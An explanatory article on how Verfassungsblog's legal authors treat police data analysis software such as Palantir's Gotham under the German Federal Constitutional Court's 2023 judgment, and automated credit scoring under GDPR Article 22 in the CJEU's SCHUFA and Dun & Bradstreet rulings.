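# Verfassungsblog on automated decisions, police data analysis and fundamental rights

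## What Verfassungsblog is and which rights are at stake

Verfassungsblog (literally "constitution blog") is an open-access website in Berlin where lawyers comment on constitutional law in German and English, often within days of a ruling or a bill. Maximilian Steinbeis, a legal journalist and writer, founded it in 2009. According to Verfassungsblog's *Who we are*, he and Verena Vortisch direct the non-profit company behind the site, and the chief editor is Maxim Bönnemann, a lawyer with a doctorate from Humboldt University. The site publishes about 800 articles a year, and more than 3,500 people have written for it, according to Verfassungsblog's *What we do*. Most contributors are legal scholars, and the others work in legal practice, public administration or politics.

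These authors often write about software that links, scores or sorts people. Some posts deal with automated data analysis by the police, which uses software to link police data sets and search them for connections between people, places, objects and events. The best-known product of this kind is Gotham, from the US company Palantir. Other posts deal with private credit scores or forecasts of who will commit a crime.

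Editors commission some posts, and authors submit others. At least one member of the six-person editorial staff reviews every text, and advisory board members also read some. The author and editors then revise the text in one to three rounds. Verfassungsblog's *Submission Guidelines* (2025) recommend 1,500 words, and the editors will probably ask for cuts if a text exceeds 2,000. Authors should state a sharp thesis in the first paragraph and defend it against the objections they expect. Posts use hyperlinks instead of footnotes, and authors who analyse a judgment must cite paragraph numbers, which makes posts on court rulings fairly easy to check.

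Since 2011 the blog has also run debates, in which several authors write on one topic over a few days or weeks. The most recent one on police software opened on 26 August 2026 with an introduction, *Die Vermessung des Verdachts* ("Measuring Suspicion"), in which Trapp (2026), the blog's editor for security and criminal law, asked what changes when software helps determine what the state sees at all. Many debates later become edited books. Since January 2023 the editors have bundled each month's posts into an edition called *Verfassungsblatt*, partly for scholars who want something more traditional for their publication lists. Institutions that help fund the blog now get each edition a year before everyone else, but the posts stay free. They carry a CC BY-SA licence, so anyone may copy, adapt or sell them, provided they name the author and share the result under the same terms.

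Posts on Verfassungsblog have no legal force, unlike judgments of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which bind every authority in the country. They also don't have to pass the outside peer review that most scientific journals require. This difference contributed to the blog's removal from the Directory of Open Access Journals, the central index of such publications. The blog learned of the removal in January 2025, and its appeal failed. In *Access Denied* (2025), the blog's staff attributed the decision to its format of short analyses, quick publication and hyperlinked references. According to a later Verfassungsblog post, the directory accepted purely editorial review only in the arts and humanities. Verfassungsblog replied that it does not rely on editorial review alone and that German legal publishing widely accepts the way it works. A post about a ruling deserves about as much trust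 as the paragraphs of the ruling that it cites.

The blog format lets scholars publish quickly. Nikolas Eisentraut, a public lawyer in Hannover, says journal articles take several months to appear and monographs several years, and he sees blogs as the place where scholars make a first assessment. Christoph Möllers of Humboldt University adds that other scholars cite the posts, that courts sometimes do, and that they come up in ministry discussions before a bill reaches parliament. Both wrote as supporters for Verfassungsblog's *Open Access* page, so they are not neutral sources.

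At least one expert opinion sent to a parliament cites Verfassungsblog posts. In February 2026 Kristin Pfeffer, a law professor at Hamburg's police university, sent the parliament of Lower Saxony her *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Niedersächsischen Polizei- und Ordnungsbehördengesetzes* (2026), on a bill that would allow automated data analysis. Pfeffer wrote that systems of this kind count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, citing a December 2024 post by Schöndorf-Haubold and Giogios in a footnote. A few pages later she narrows this classification to cases where the police use the software for certain purposes that the Act lists. Another footnote cites a January 2026 post by Bieker and Nolan, only to document scholars' angry criticism of what was then still a proposal to loosen the rules on high-risk systems.

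### Authors who are also parties to the argument

Pfeffer later wrote in the blog's 2026 debate, and was not the only contributor with a previous role in the matter. The clearest example is Tobias Singelnstein, a law professor in Frankfurt who represents the people challenging Hesse's revised police law before the Federal Constitutional Court. The complaint that opened that case in June 2024, *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (Singelnstein, 2024), challenges the provision under which the Hesse police use Gotham. Singelnstein (2022) had also written to the Court on behalf of the complainants in the earlier Hesse case, which the Court decided in February 2023. In the blog's debate, *Palantir als Türöffner für die Dystopie* ("Palantir as a Door-Opener for Dystopia"; Singelnstein and Dankenbring, 2026) argued that Gotham looks like a gain in efficiency but opens the way to a new form of social control.

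Verfassungsblog's *Submit an Article* excludes people with a legal, representative or advisory role in their topic, as well as academics who have taken part in legal proceedings. Read literally, that covers Singelnstein. But the exclusion applies only "as a general rule", and the editors invite authors with such a role to contact them before submitting, which leaves room for exceptions.

None of this makes the arguments wrong, and lawyers who have spent years on a case often know the statute better than anyone. But a post by counsel for one side is closer to advocacy than to independent review. The circle of contributors is also small. In the 2024 complaint, Singelnstein quotes a legal commentary by Michael Bäuerle, another contributor to the 2026 debate, who had called the changes to Hesse's law a "wordy sham restriction". Posts that agree may therefore not be fully independent of one another.

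### The legal terms

Suppose a woman calls the police because someone has broken into the flat next door. An officer writes down her name, address and phone number. Most of the relevant constitutional law can be explained by what may happen to that note.

*Informational self-determination* is the German constitutional right to decide, in principle, who may use one's personal data and for what. The neighbour could rely on it if the police passed her number to an insurance company. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, does not name this right. The Federal Constitutional Court derived it in a 1983 census case from the general freedom of action in Article 2(1) together with human dignity in Article 1(1).

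The right holds only "in principle" because the state may restrict it. An *interference* is a state act that restricts a fundamental right and therefore needs a legal basis and a justification. The officer's storage of the neighbour's number in a police database is an interference, and quite possibly a lawful one. Calling an act an interference only raises the question of whether it is lawful, though people new to German constitutional law tend to hear the word as an accusation. The number of people an interference affects can also be disputed. In the complaint, Singelnstein argues that running analysis software over stored data interferes with the rights of everyone whose personal data it processes, including people who are not suspected of anything.

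Whether an interference is justified usually depends on *proportionality*, the test that it must be suitable, necessary and not excessive for a legitimate aim. Reading the whole street's phone records might well lead police to the burglar, but it fails the test if a fingerprint would do, or if the intrusion outweighs the loss of one television. In practice, the Court more often uses the test to narrow police powers than to abolish them. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* ("New Game, New Luck"), counts almost three dozen earlier decisions on the security authorities' information powers in which the Court did not reject the instrument altogether but required the legislature to improve the details. Bäuerle reads the 2023 judgment on police data analysis as following the same pattern.

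*Purpose limitation* is the rule that data collected for one purpose may be used for another only with a separate justification. If the police have a neighbour's phone number so that they can ask what she heard one night, they need a further reason to use it in a search for participants in a demonstration. Software that pools many data sets makes this rule harder to follow because its usefulness depends on data collected elsewhere for other purposes.

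An *intervention threshold* is the set of facts that must exist before the police may use a power. A credible tip that a named man will break into a particular shop tonight would meet the threshold for many powers, but a feeling that the district is getting rougher would not. The strictest threshold commonly used in German police laws is a specific danger (*konkrete Gefahr*), which means that harm is likely soon unless someone intervenes. An identifiable danger (*konkretisierte Gefahr*) requires less. Under the wording Hesse adopted in 2023, there must be factual indications that people will commit offences within a foreseeable period and in a manner that is definite at least in kind. Some powers apply even earlier, for the "preventive combating" of crimes that nobody can yet describe in any detail.

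Thresholds and proportionality are linked. The more serious the interference, the firmer the facts must be and the more important the interest the police are protecting must be. Much of the dispute over police software is therefore about how serious the interference is, because that determines nearly everything else.

### Preventing danger and prosecuting crime

German lawyers distinguish sharply between two police tasks. Preventing danger (*Gefahrenabwehr*) means stopping harm before it happens, such as a break-in that police have been tipped off about. Prosecution (*Strafverfolgung*) means finding and convicting whoever committed a past offence. The police acts of the sixteen federal states govern most prevention, and the federal Code of Criminal Procedure governs prosecution. So when Hesse or Hamburg writes a rule on data analysis into its police act, the rule covers prevention. Preventive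 analysis may start with much less than the offence a prosecutor starts with, which is why thresholds matter so much here, and why Singelnstein and Dankenbring worry about police control that begins ever earlier, before there is a specific danger.

EU law does not make this distinction. As Pfeffer explained to the Lower Saxony parliament, the AI Act uses a single term for law enforcement that covers preventing, investigating and prosecuting offences as well as averting threats to public security, and most other member states do not separate these tasks as Germany does. A German reader will easily read *Strafverfolgung* in the German text of the Act too narrowly.

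### Which court decides what

The Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe reviews German statutes against the Basic Law. Anyone who believes that the state has violated their own fundamental rights can lodge a constitutional complaint there. With most statutes, complainants have to wait until an authority applies the law to them. But people under secret surveillance rarely find out about it, so the Court lets complainants challenge a surveillance statute itself if they can show with some probability that it will affect them. Singelnstein's clients, some of them activists or members of a fan scene who have had earlier contact with the police, rely on this route.

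If the complaint succeeds, the Court can declare the provision void, or declare it incompatible with the Basic Law and leave the legislature to repair it. The Court also decides which rights a power must be measured against. In June 2025 the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2025), as the Court is called in German, held that a power to secretly break into someone's device and collect data, including ongoing communications, must be measured against both the secrecy of telecommunications and a separate right that protects IT systems.

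The EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets EU law when national courts refer questions to it, and the national court then decides its own case in light of the answer. The Court of Justice does not test German statutes against the Basic Law and cannot strike them down.

The two bodies of law overlap, however. According to Pfeffer, where EU law has fully harmonised a field, as with parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights apply in place of those in the Basic Law. Since a 2019 decision, the Karlsruhe court has itself applied the Charter in such fields. Where EU law harmonises only in part, member states can still make some of their own rules. Pfeffer places police data analysis in this second category, so a state's police law must satisfy the Basic Law as well as the EU directive on data protection in policing and the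 AI Act.

Neither EU instrument covers national security, but the EU Court reads the term narrowly. It includes preventing terrorism but not fighting serious crime in general. Pfeffer therefore concluded that the EU rules applied to the Lower Saxony bill except for its parts on terrorist offences and threats to the existence of the state.

This is why the two best-known rulings came from different courts. Complainants challenged police laws passed by Hesse and Hamburg at the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe. Credit scores fall under the GDPR, so the case about the German credit agency SCHUFA went to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg. That case depended on Article 22, the rule against decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person.

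Three questions recur in the blog's posts on these cases. When does analysing data that the police already hold interfere with the rights of the people in it, and how seriously? When is a score already a decision about someone? And when does a prediction discriminate if the software doesn't use a person's sex or origin but does use features correlated with them?

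## When does analysing police data interfere with rights?

The police usually already hold the data that analysis software searches, and they collected most of it lawfully. The Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 February 2023* (2023) that running the software still interferes with the informational self-determination of everyone whose data is searched. The court did not forbid such analysis, and most of the judgment concerns how serious the interference is and what the police must know before they may start.

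### Two provisions and one platform

Hesse bought Gotham in 2017 and ran it under the name hessenDATA. Its parliament created a legal basis for the software only a year later, in § 25a of the state's police act. Hamburg copied most of that text into § 49 of its police data act in 2019, but its police had never used the power by the time of the judgment. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), which brings test cases on civil liberties, and several other groups lodged the complaint against Hesse's law in 2019.

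Both provisions let the police link separate databases in "justified individual cases" and look for connections between people, groups, organisations, objects and events. The first alternative in each provision allowed this as a precaution against serious offences listed in the Code of Criminal Procedure, and the second allowed it to avert a danger to certain legal interests. The Court reviewed only the intervention threshold in the first alternative, because the complainants had not shown in enough detail how the rest might violate their rights.

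HessenDATA drew automatically on three databases: POLAS for law enforcement data, CRIME-ST for data kept for future investigations, and the case management system ComVor. The police could also analyse the contents of seized phones, internal police messages and phone traffic data. A single radio cell query, which retrieves the connections made through a mobile phone mast, produces around 100,000 pieces of data. Hesse's interior ministry told the Court that 2,099 people had access and that the police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year. About 12,000 of those relied on the first alternative, which the Court later rejected.

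ComVor, which caused the most trouble, holds crime reports and notes on road accidents, including the details of witnesses and people who only called to report something. The ministry argued that nobody in it was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because a person becomes involved as soon as a case file mentions them.

### Why old data can cause a new interference

Reusing data needs its own justification, under rules that the Court drew together in its 2016 ruling on the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA). That ruling was also a "yes, but", accepting the powers in principle and attaching conditions. If the same authority pursues the same task and protects the same interests, it may treat old data as a lead without meeting the original threshold again. Police may use data for a new purpose only if, hypothetically, they could lawfully collect it again for that purpose by equally intrusive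 means. The data must also offer a specific lead in the case at hand. Recordings from bugged homes and data from hacked devices may be reused only if there is an acute or at least an identifiable danger.

Police officers have always pieced together notes from different files, and the Court saw nothing unusual in that. But the purpose limitation rules date from a time when people did most of the linking, and the amount of work they could manage limited what they could find out. The rules did not anticipate analysis software, which is designed to remove that limit. The Court called this a legitimate aim, but the software also lets the police generate profiles of someone's movements, behaviour and relationships that nobody could compile by hand, and arrive at suspicions that nobody held before. This new knowledge can make the analysis a separate interference, on top of the reuse of the data.

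How seriously police data analysis interferes with rights depends on which data and methods the statute permits. A law that allows only data about suspects and their close contacts interferes less than one that allows data about witnesses. The interference is also less serious if the law excludes biometric data, intelligence service data or social media posts, sets short retention periods, or requires officers to add files by hand for each search. Checking one name for matches is a minor interference. An open search for statistical anomalies, without a search term from a known case, is much more serious, and automated assessments of how dangerous a person is are especially serious. The interference is generally less serious if the software only identifies dangerous places.

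Suppose that two years after the neighbour reported the burglary, officers in Hesse are looking into a man who may be planning an arson attack. They search for his name, and the platform finds a seized phone that contains both his number and hers. ComVor supplies her name and address from the burglary file. The police collected these details to solve one crime and now use them to prevent another, which is a change of purpose. An officer who sees the link may decide to look into her as well, though she has done nothing to prompt it. The risk that police will pursue uninvolved people is one of the Court's main reasons for calling an interference serious. The interference would have been slight if the software had compared her record within seconds and found nothing, because the Court counts quick non-matches as a mitigating factor.

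So whether the police may run this search at all depends on how much they already know about the arson plan. The Court distinguished three levels:

| Severity of the analysis | What the law must require |
|---|---|
| Serious, for example because it allows detailed profiles or exposes uninvolved people to investigation | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, limb, liberty or the security of the state |
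| Less serious, because the law limits data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of at least considerable weight, or a lower threshold if a particularly weighty interest is at stake |
| No deeper insight than officers could realistically gain by hand, or results about places only | Purpose limitation may be enough |

An identifiable danger requires specific facts that show the kind of incident, a foreseeable time, and who is involved, precisely enough for the police to aim the measure at those people. In the arson example, a message from the man that names a building and a week would probably meet this standard. General police experience is not enough, nor is a feeling that he is the type to commit arson. Even at the lowest level, the police may not analyse personal data without any grounds.

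Legislatures can therefore either permit broad analysis but require an identifiable danger, or let the police start earlier but restrict the data and methods. If they choose the second option, the statute itself must set the basic limits. Authorities may fill in technical details, but they must document and publish them.

The Hesse and Hamburg laws set almost no limits on data or methods and still allowed analysis long before any identifiable danger. Hesse argued that in practice its police analysed data only when they suspected that someone had already committed a listed offence and expected similar ones to follow. The judges answered that § 25a did not contain this restriction. It also did not matter that the software could not yet do everything the law allowed, because the Court measures severity by what a statute permits rather than by current police practice.

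### What the Court said about self-learning systems

The wording of both laws also permitted self-learning systems. Hamburg had tried to exclude them by replacing the word "analysis" (*Datenanalyse*) with "interpretation" (*Datenauswertung*), but the judges found no significant difference between the two terms.

They worried that such systems automatically refine the search profiles officers use, or create new ones, and may then rate individuals. As the system learns, it can move so far from its original programming that nobody can properly check the results. Software from private companies or foreign states adds the risk that outsiders manipulate or read the data unnoticed.

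The police may therefore use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards, and a legislature that wants to allow analysis before there is an identifiable danger must expressly exclude such systems in the statute. These rules fall well short of a general ban. The Court did not say which safeguards would be enough, because the complainants had not properly raised the point.

### The outcome in each state

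The Court declared the first alternative of Hamburg's § 49 void. It declared the matching part of Hesse's § 25a merely incompatible with the Basic Law and let it apply until 30 September 2023 at the latest, because Hesse's police were using the power every day. The second alternative remained in force in both states.

In the meantime, Hesse's police had to work under much stricter conditions. They needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious offence, and circumstances in the individual case that made similar offences threatening life, limb or the security of the state likely. They had to give written reasons each time, including why the data they used was suitable, and leave out information from phone tapping, traffic data, undercover officers, long-term observation and similarly serious measures. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press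 release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), these conditions did not predetermine what Hesse's parliament could enact afterwards.

### The case for the tools

In its official reasons for § 25a, Hesse described separate police systems, each with its own users, purposes and types of data, and said that signs of an imminent crime could go unnoticed between them. The state cited the murders committed across Germany by the NSU, a neo-Nazi group, as the clearest example of poor information flow. It also told the Court that investigators of terrorism and organised crime face ever larger and more varied streams of data, which they can hardly cover with conventional searches under time pressure.

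The judges largely accepted this. They held that automated analysis is suitable for preventing serious crime and that no less intrusive means would work equally well. The judgment offers little support for abolishing the tools altogether.

The Bund Deutscher Kriminalbeamter, Germany's association of detectives, took the ruling as a mandate. In its *Automatisierte Datenauswertung* (2023), published the next day, its chair Dirk Peglow stressed that the Court had found automated analysis permissible for preventing serious crime. He called on all the states to pass rules that comply with the constitution as quickly as possible, so that officers no longer had to fight criminal and terrorist networks with twenty-year-old methods. The statement gives no figures on crimes that such software has solved or prevented.

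### How authors on the blog read the judgment

Verfassungsblog, which is known for its speed, was slow to respond to the judgment. None of the titles in *02/2023 Februar* (2023), *03/2023 März* (2023) or *04/2023 April* (2023) is about it. The closest is a February post on another court's ruling about phone data in asylum procedures. In March the blog published ten posts on parties and elections, most of them on the reform of federal electoral law. It discussed the judgment later, and mainly covered what legislatures did with it.

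Bäuerle reads the judgment as one more demand that legislators fix defective laws, and describes what followed as a wave of new legislation. That description fits the judgment. The Court explained at length how to write a valid law, so even parliaments that had never considered such a power now had instructions for creating one.

An earlier post, Verfassungsblog's *Welche Daten?* (2024) ("Which Data?"), responded to a draft from the Federal Interior Ministry. It argued that the legislature must do more to protect uninvolved people from having their data processed, and that the draft raised questions the Court had left open. The point about open questions is plainly right, because the judges expressly declined to decide whether a law that already requires an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest must also limit data and methods. The call for more protection has a good deal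 of support in the judgment, but no holding requires it. Data on uninvolved people makes an interference more serious, and the police may not use datasets that could never serve the purpose of the search. But a witness's file often could serve that purpose, and nothing in the judgment clearly excludes it once there is an identifiable danger.

Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* ("The Analysis Forgets Nothing"), consider it settled that data analysis is a substantial and separate interference. This is slightly too strong, because the Court said that severity varies and that some analysis may need only purpose limitation. They mainly complain that legislators barely use the controls the Court offered them, above all the choice of datasets. The judgment sets out those controls in detail but doesn't require every legislature to use them. A law that admits nearly all police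 data may still pass if its threshold is high enough, though the Court left open a question whose answer could change this. The criticism is therefore strongest against laws that let the police begin analysis before there is an identifiable danger.

To prepare for analysis, the police can merge their records into a permanent pool that includes victims, witnesses and bystanders. In *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* ("Unconstitutional Super-Database"), Botta (2026) regards this pooling as a serious interference in itself, even before any search takes place. Botta considers the existing and planned laws unconstitutional because they set no threshold or time limit for storing data in the pool. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association that spoke at the Court's hearing, also stressed in a statement on Hesse's system that the merging is permanent.

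The judgment gives Botta's argument some support. The Court counted the joining of previously unconnected data as part of the interference, treated retention periods as relevant to its severity, and required a maximum period if the pool takes in large amounts of phone traffic data. But it tied its finding to the analysis and never ruled on the pool by itself. Hesse could also reply that hessenDATA synchronises with its source systems, so records deleted there disappear from the platform too. At best, that answers the objection about the time limit, but not the one about the missing threshold. If the Court agreed with Botta, even a strict threshold for searching would not be enough to make a law constitutional, because the interference would begin with the storage.

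### The laws since 2023

In May 2023 Germany's data protection authorities reminded legislators that how severely an analysis interferes with rights depends on its data and methods. Their joint resolution, Datenschutzkonferenz's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023), covered the intelligence services as well as the police.

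Hesse revised § 25a with a law of 29 June 2023, three months before the deadline, and Hamburg also rewrote its provision. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, announced a legal basis for the state's own analysis system, VeRA, according to the trade magazine euro security (2023). The legal basis is now Article 61a of Bavaria's police act, as amended by a law of 23 July 2024.

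Other states followed with bills. In February 2026, Pfeffer called the power proposed in Lower Saxony extremely intrusive. A bill in Saxony-Anhalt provided for "operative" analysis in individual cases and "strategic" analysis, according to the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte. The legislatures also have to take into account the EU's AI Act, which, according to Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother Is Analyzing You* (2024), sharpens the existing requirements for police data analysis.

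Draft federal laws from 2026 would let the BKA and the federal police analyse data across separate investigations and compare biometric data with public material from the internet. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF, 2026) objected in April that the draft contained no rules to protect highly sensitive police data from errors, leaks or manipulation, and that it let the police pass data to private companies for training AI. The GFF is a party to this dispute because it fights such laws in court, but its objection is specific enough to check against the bill.

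A separate federal bill, still a government proposal in early September 2026, concerns prosecution. The Court had noted that Hesse's police could not use § 25a to investigate past crimes, because it is a preventive power. The bill would add §§ 98d and 98e to the Code of Criminal Procedure, allowing biometric searches and automated data analysis for that purpose. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* ("The State as a Digital Vassal"), criticises the thresholds as too low and the lack of a judge's approval, and warns of dependence on platforms such as Gotham. Thresholds were also the central concern of the 2023 judgment, but the Court did not demand a judge's approval. It mentioned written reasons, data protection officers and random checks as forms of oversight, though it did not review oversight in that case.

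The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, had already passed the reform of the intelligence services by 16 November 2026, when Buchheim and Harnisch (2026) examined its AI powers in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*. *Zeitenwende* ("turning point") is the German catchword for the changed security situation since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Buchheim and Harnisch argue that the bill uses this sense of urgency like a magic formula to escape established requirements for how the state makes decisions. They also find it hard to understand why the bill restrains the foreign service (BND) and the domestic service (BfV) differently, although the domestic service deserves stricter control.

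Several complaints allow the Court to return to the subject. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2022) published the oldest in October 2022, before the judgment. It challenges § 23(6) of North Rhine-Westphalia's police act, which allows the police to merge and analyse data automatically. In the 2024 complaint against Hesse's revised law, Singelnstein challenges each of the three grounds on which the police may now start an analysis. In a complaint of 23 July 2025 against Bavaria's Article 61a, the complainants also invoke the secrecy of telecommunications and the inviolability of the home. In September 2026 Bäuerle wrote that complaints against two of the new laws were before the Court, presumably those of Hesse and Bavaria.

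## When does a score count as a decision?

The police usually run their analysis software and act on the results themselves. In consumer lending, a credit agency often calculates the score and a bank uses it to decide on a loan, so each can point to the other when a customer asks for reasons.

A lender refused a loan to a German consumer, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96%, according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), a Verfassungsblog post on the case. SCHUFA also explained in broad terms that it groups people with similar characteristics and assumes that each will behave as the others did. But it called the individual factors and their weights a trade secret, and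 said that its business partners make the actual decisions.

In October 2018, OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) whether calculating the score was already an automated decision under Article 22 GDPR. On 7 December 2023, the CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling, that calculating a score is such a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract with the person.

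### What Article 22 requires

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging human behaviour solely by automated processing.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Although the article is worded as a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, the CJEU reads it as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody invokes the right.

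Three exceptions allow automated decisions. The decision may be necessary for a contract between the person and a data controller (a company or authority that decides how it uses personal data). EU or national law may authorise it, if that law contains suitable safeguards. Or the person may give explicit consent. Even then, the person must at least be able to have a human step in, give their own view and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

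So a score that counts as a decision can still be lawful. OQ's more immediate reason to care about the classification was access to information. Articles 13 to 15 GDPR entitle people affected by an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences. SCHUFA had refused to give her most of this.

### The Court's two arguments

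The first argument rests on the wording of Article 22 and on how banks use scores. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the term broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is insufficient, so the judges concluded that such a score affects the applicant at least significantly.

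The judges applied the automation condition to SCHUFA's calculation and did not ask how the bank's staff handled the application. So the score seems to stay within Article 22 even if an employee signs the refusal, as long as the bank relies strongly on it. EU data protection authorities took a similar position in their 2017 guidelines, which, as Rijo notes, require human involvement to be more than "a token review".

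The CJEU's second argument is that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in legal protection and create a risk that companies would get around Article 22. SCHUFA's calculation would then be mere preparation, so OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA. The bank would owe her one but generally could not give it, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA arrived at the score. This argument applies more widely than the first, which depends on one German court's account of lending practice. The same gap can arise wherever one company does the calculation and another acts on it.

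The CJEU did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law, which depended on whether one of the exceptions applied. The only German provision in question was § 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which allows companies to use scores if, among other things, the data are demonstrably relevant, the method is scientifically recognised and the calculation does not rely on addresses alone. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about this provision because it regulates how companies use a score but not how an agency produces one. The CJEU left it to that court to check whether § 31 met the requirements for an exception, and added that without a valid legal basis SCHUFA would automatically breach the prohibition.

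### One score, two banks

Genicot published his post a week after the ruling and welcomed the result. He thought the Court had recognised that scoring someone is very often already a decision, and had given Article 22 real effect. He also expected the ruling to matter far beyond SCHUFA, wherever one organisation, private or public, uses a score or profile that another produced.

He objects that the same score can be a decision in one case and not in another, depending on what the buyer does with it. Suppose OQ applies to two banks with her score of 85.96%. The first rejects everyone below 90%, and no employee looks at anything else. The second considers the score together with her salary, rent and savings, and regularly lends to people who score lower than she does. SCHUFA used the same data and formula both times, yet it has made an automated decision about her in the first case and probably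 not in the second. If both banks turn her down, she can demand to know the logic behind the score because of the first refusal but perhaps not because of the second.

This is a fair reading of the ruling, since the Court's answer covers only scores on which the recipient "draws strongly". The judges gave no measure for that phrase beyond the case before them, where a bad score almost always led to refusal. A bank that turns down two thirds of applicants with low scores would be harder to classify. The German Constitutional Court avoided this kind of difficulty in 2023 by relying on the text of the police laws, but SCHUFA's obligations depend on how other companies currently use its scores.

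The agency also has to act before it can know how a bank will use the score. Article 13 requires a company to inform people when it collects data from them, and Genicot, citing Binns and Veale, argues that the duties in Articles 13 and 14 generally arise before the agency processes the data. At that point OQ may not have chosen a bank. The prohibition raises the same problem, because SCHUFA needs an exception if its score will be decisive, but it calculates the score before the bank decides how to use it. Landlords, employers and insurers may also use credit scores, each in a different way.

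The objection is weaker when someone asks for an explanation after a refusal, as OQ did under Article 15. By then a bank has used the score, and the agency can ask how. Agencies could also contractually require buyers to disclose their cutoffs, or forbid them from rejecting anyone on the score alone. That would reduce the uncertainty, but agencies would still have to trust what buyers report, and a bank that claims to weigh many factors may in practice follow the score.

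### Treating every credit score as a decision

Genicot suggests that one solution could be to treat credit agency scores as decisions in all cases. An agency would then know its duties from the start, and OQ would have the same rights whichever bank she chose. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act as a possible inspiration for EU regulators. As he describes it, the Act requires agencies to disclose a consumer's score for a reasonable fee, regardless of how anyone later uses the score, and to name the key factors that lowered it.

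The comparison supports only part of the proposal. The US provision he cites is about disclosure, whereas Article 22 starts from a prohibition. If every score were a decision, SCHUFA would need an exception for everyone it scores, including people whose bank barely looks at the result. SCHUFA has no contract with these people. The contract exception mentions "a data controller", which might let SCHUFA rely on the bank's contract with the customer, but a score that hardly influences a loan is hard to call necessary for the loan contract. If SCHUFA relied on explicit consent, it could not score people who refused, and § 31 was already in doubt. SCHUFA would also need staff to hear objections to scores that had not affected any outcome.

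Another obstacle is that Article 22 covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and a score that the second bank outweighs with a good salary may have neither. Courts could hardly ignore that condition, so the proposal probably needs new legislation. Lawmakers could make a smaller change by extending only the duty to explain and leaving the prohibition as it is. The current wording leaves room for this, because companies must explain the logic "at least" in cases under Article 22. Such a rule would also be closer to the American model.

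Under either version, OQ would learn what lowered her score, but not where the first bank set its cutoff. If the second bank refused her because of her rent, an explanation of the score would not help her. A rule for credit agencies would also leave out other organisations that pass on scores, such as the public agencies that score job seekers, where Genicot sees the same problem. But lenders don't strictly need outside scores. Banks in Belgium and France do not share customer data with each other, and neither country has credit agencies.

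### What a company has to explain

The SCHUFA ruling established who may owe an explanation but gave little guidance on what it should contain. The CJEU addressed that on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Yet the score the agency later disclosed to her showed excellent creditworthiness, according to SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt. An Austrian court found in a final decision that the agency had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least had not properly explained why it couldn't. The court enforcing that decision then asked the CJEU what the agency had to do.

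According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law may not impose a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

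If Article 22 applies to OQ's score, under this ruling SCHUFA could no longer refuse to explain it to her simply by saying that its weights are secret. Rijo reports that on 28 May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply an explanation that met the new standard.

The legal article *Dun & Bradstreet* nevertheless describes the ruling as a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest automated decisions, because it excludes in-depth technical information and adds a burdensome balancing procedure. The procedure seems to be the bigger problem for ordinary applicants. Someone who has lost a €10 phone contract has little use for a formula, but may well give up if she has to wait for an authority to examine the agency's secrets. The missing technical detail matters more to experts who want to check a scoring system for errors.

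The ruling also makes Genicot's objection more pressing. An agency now owes a fairly demanding explanation, but still only if the score counts as a decision. An agency also needs to know the bank's cutoff if it wants to tell OQ what would have changed the outcome, not just the score.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One change would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR so that an automated decision can count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Two organisations that campaign on such issues criticised the proposal. AK Europa (2026), which represents the Austrian Chamber of Labour in Brussels, called it a move away from the general ban on automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that changing the necessity test and the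 contract exception would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

For credit scores, the change would mainly make the contract exception easier to use. It would not settle when a score becomes a decision, which would still depend on what the credit agencies' customers do.

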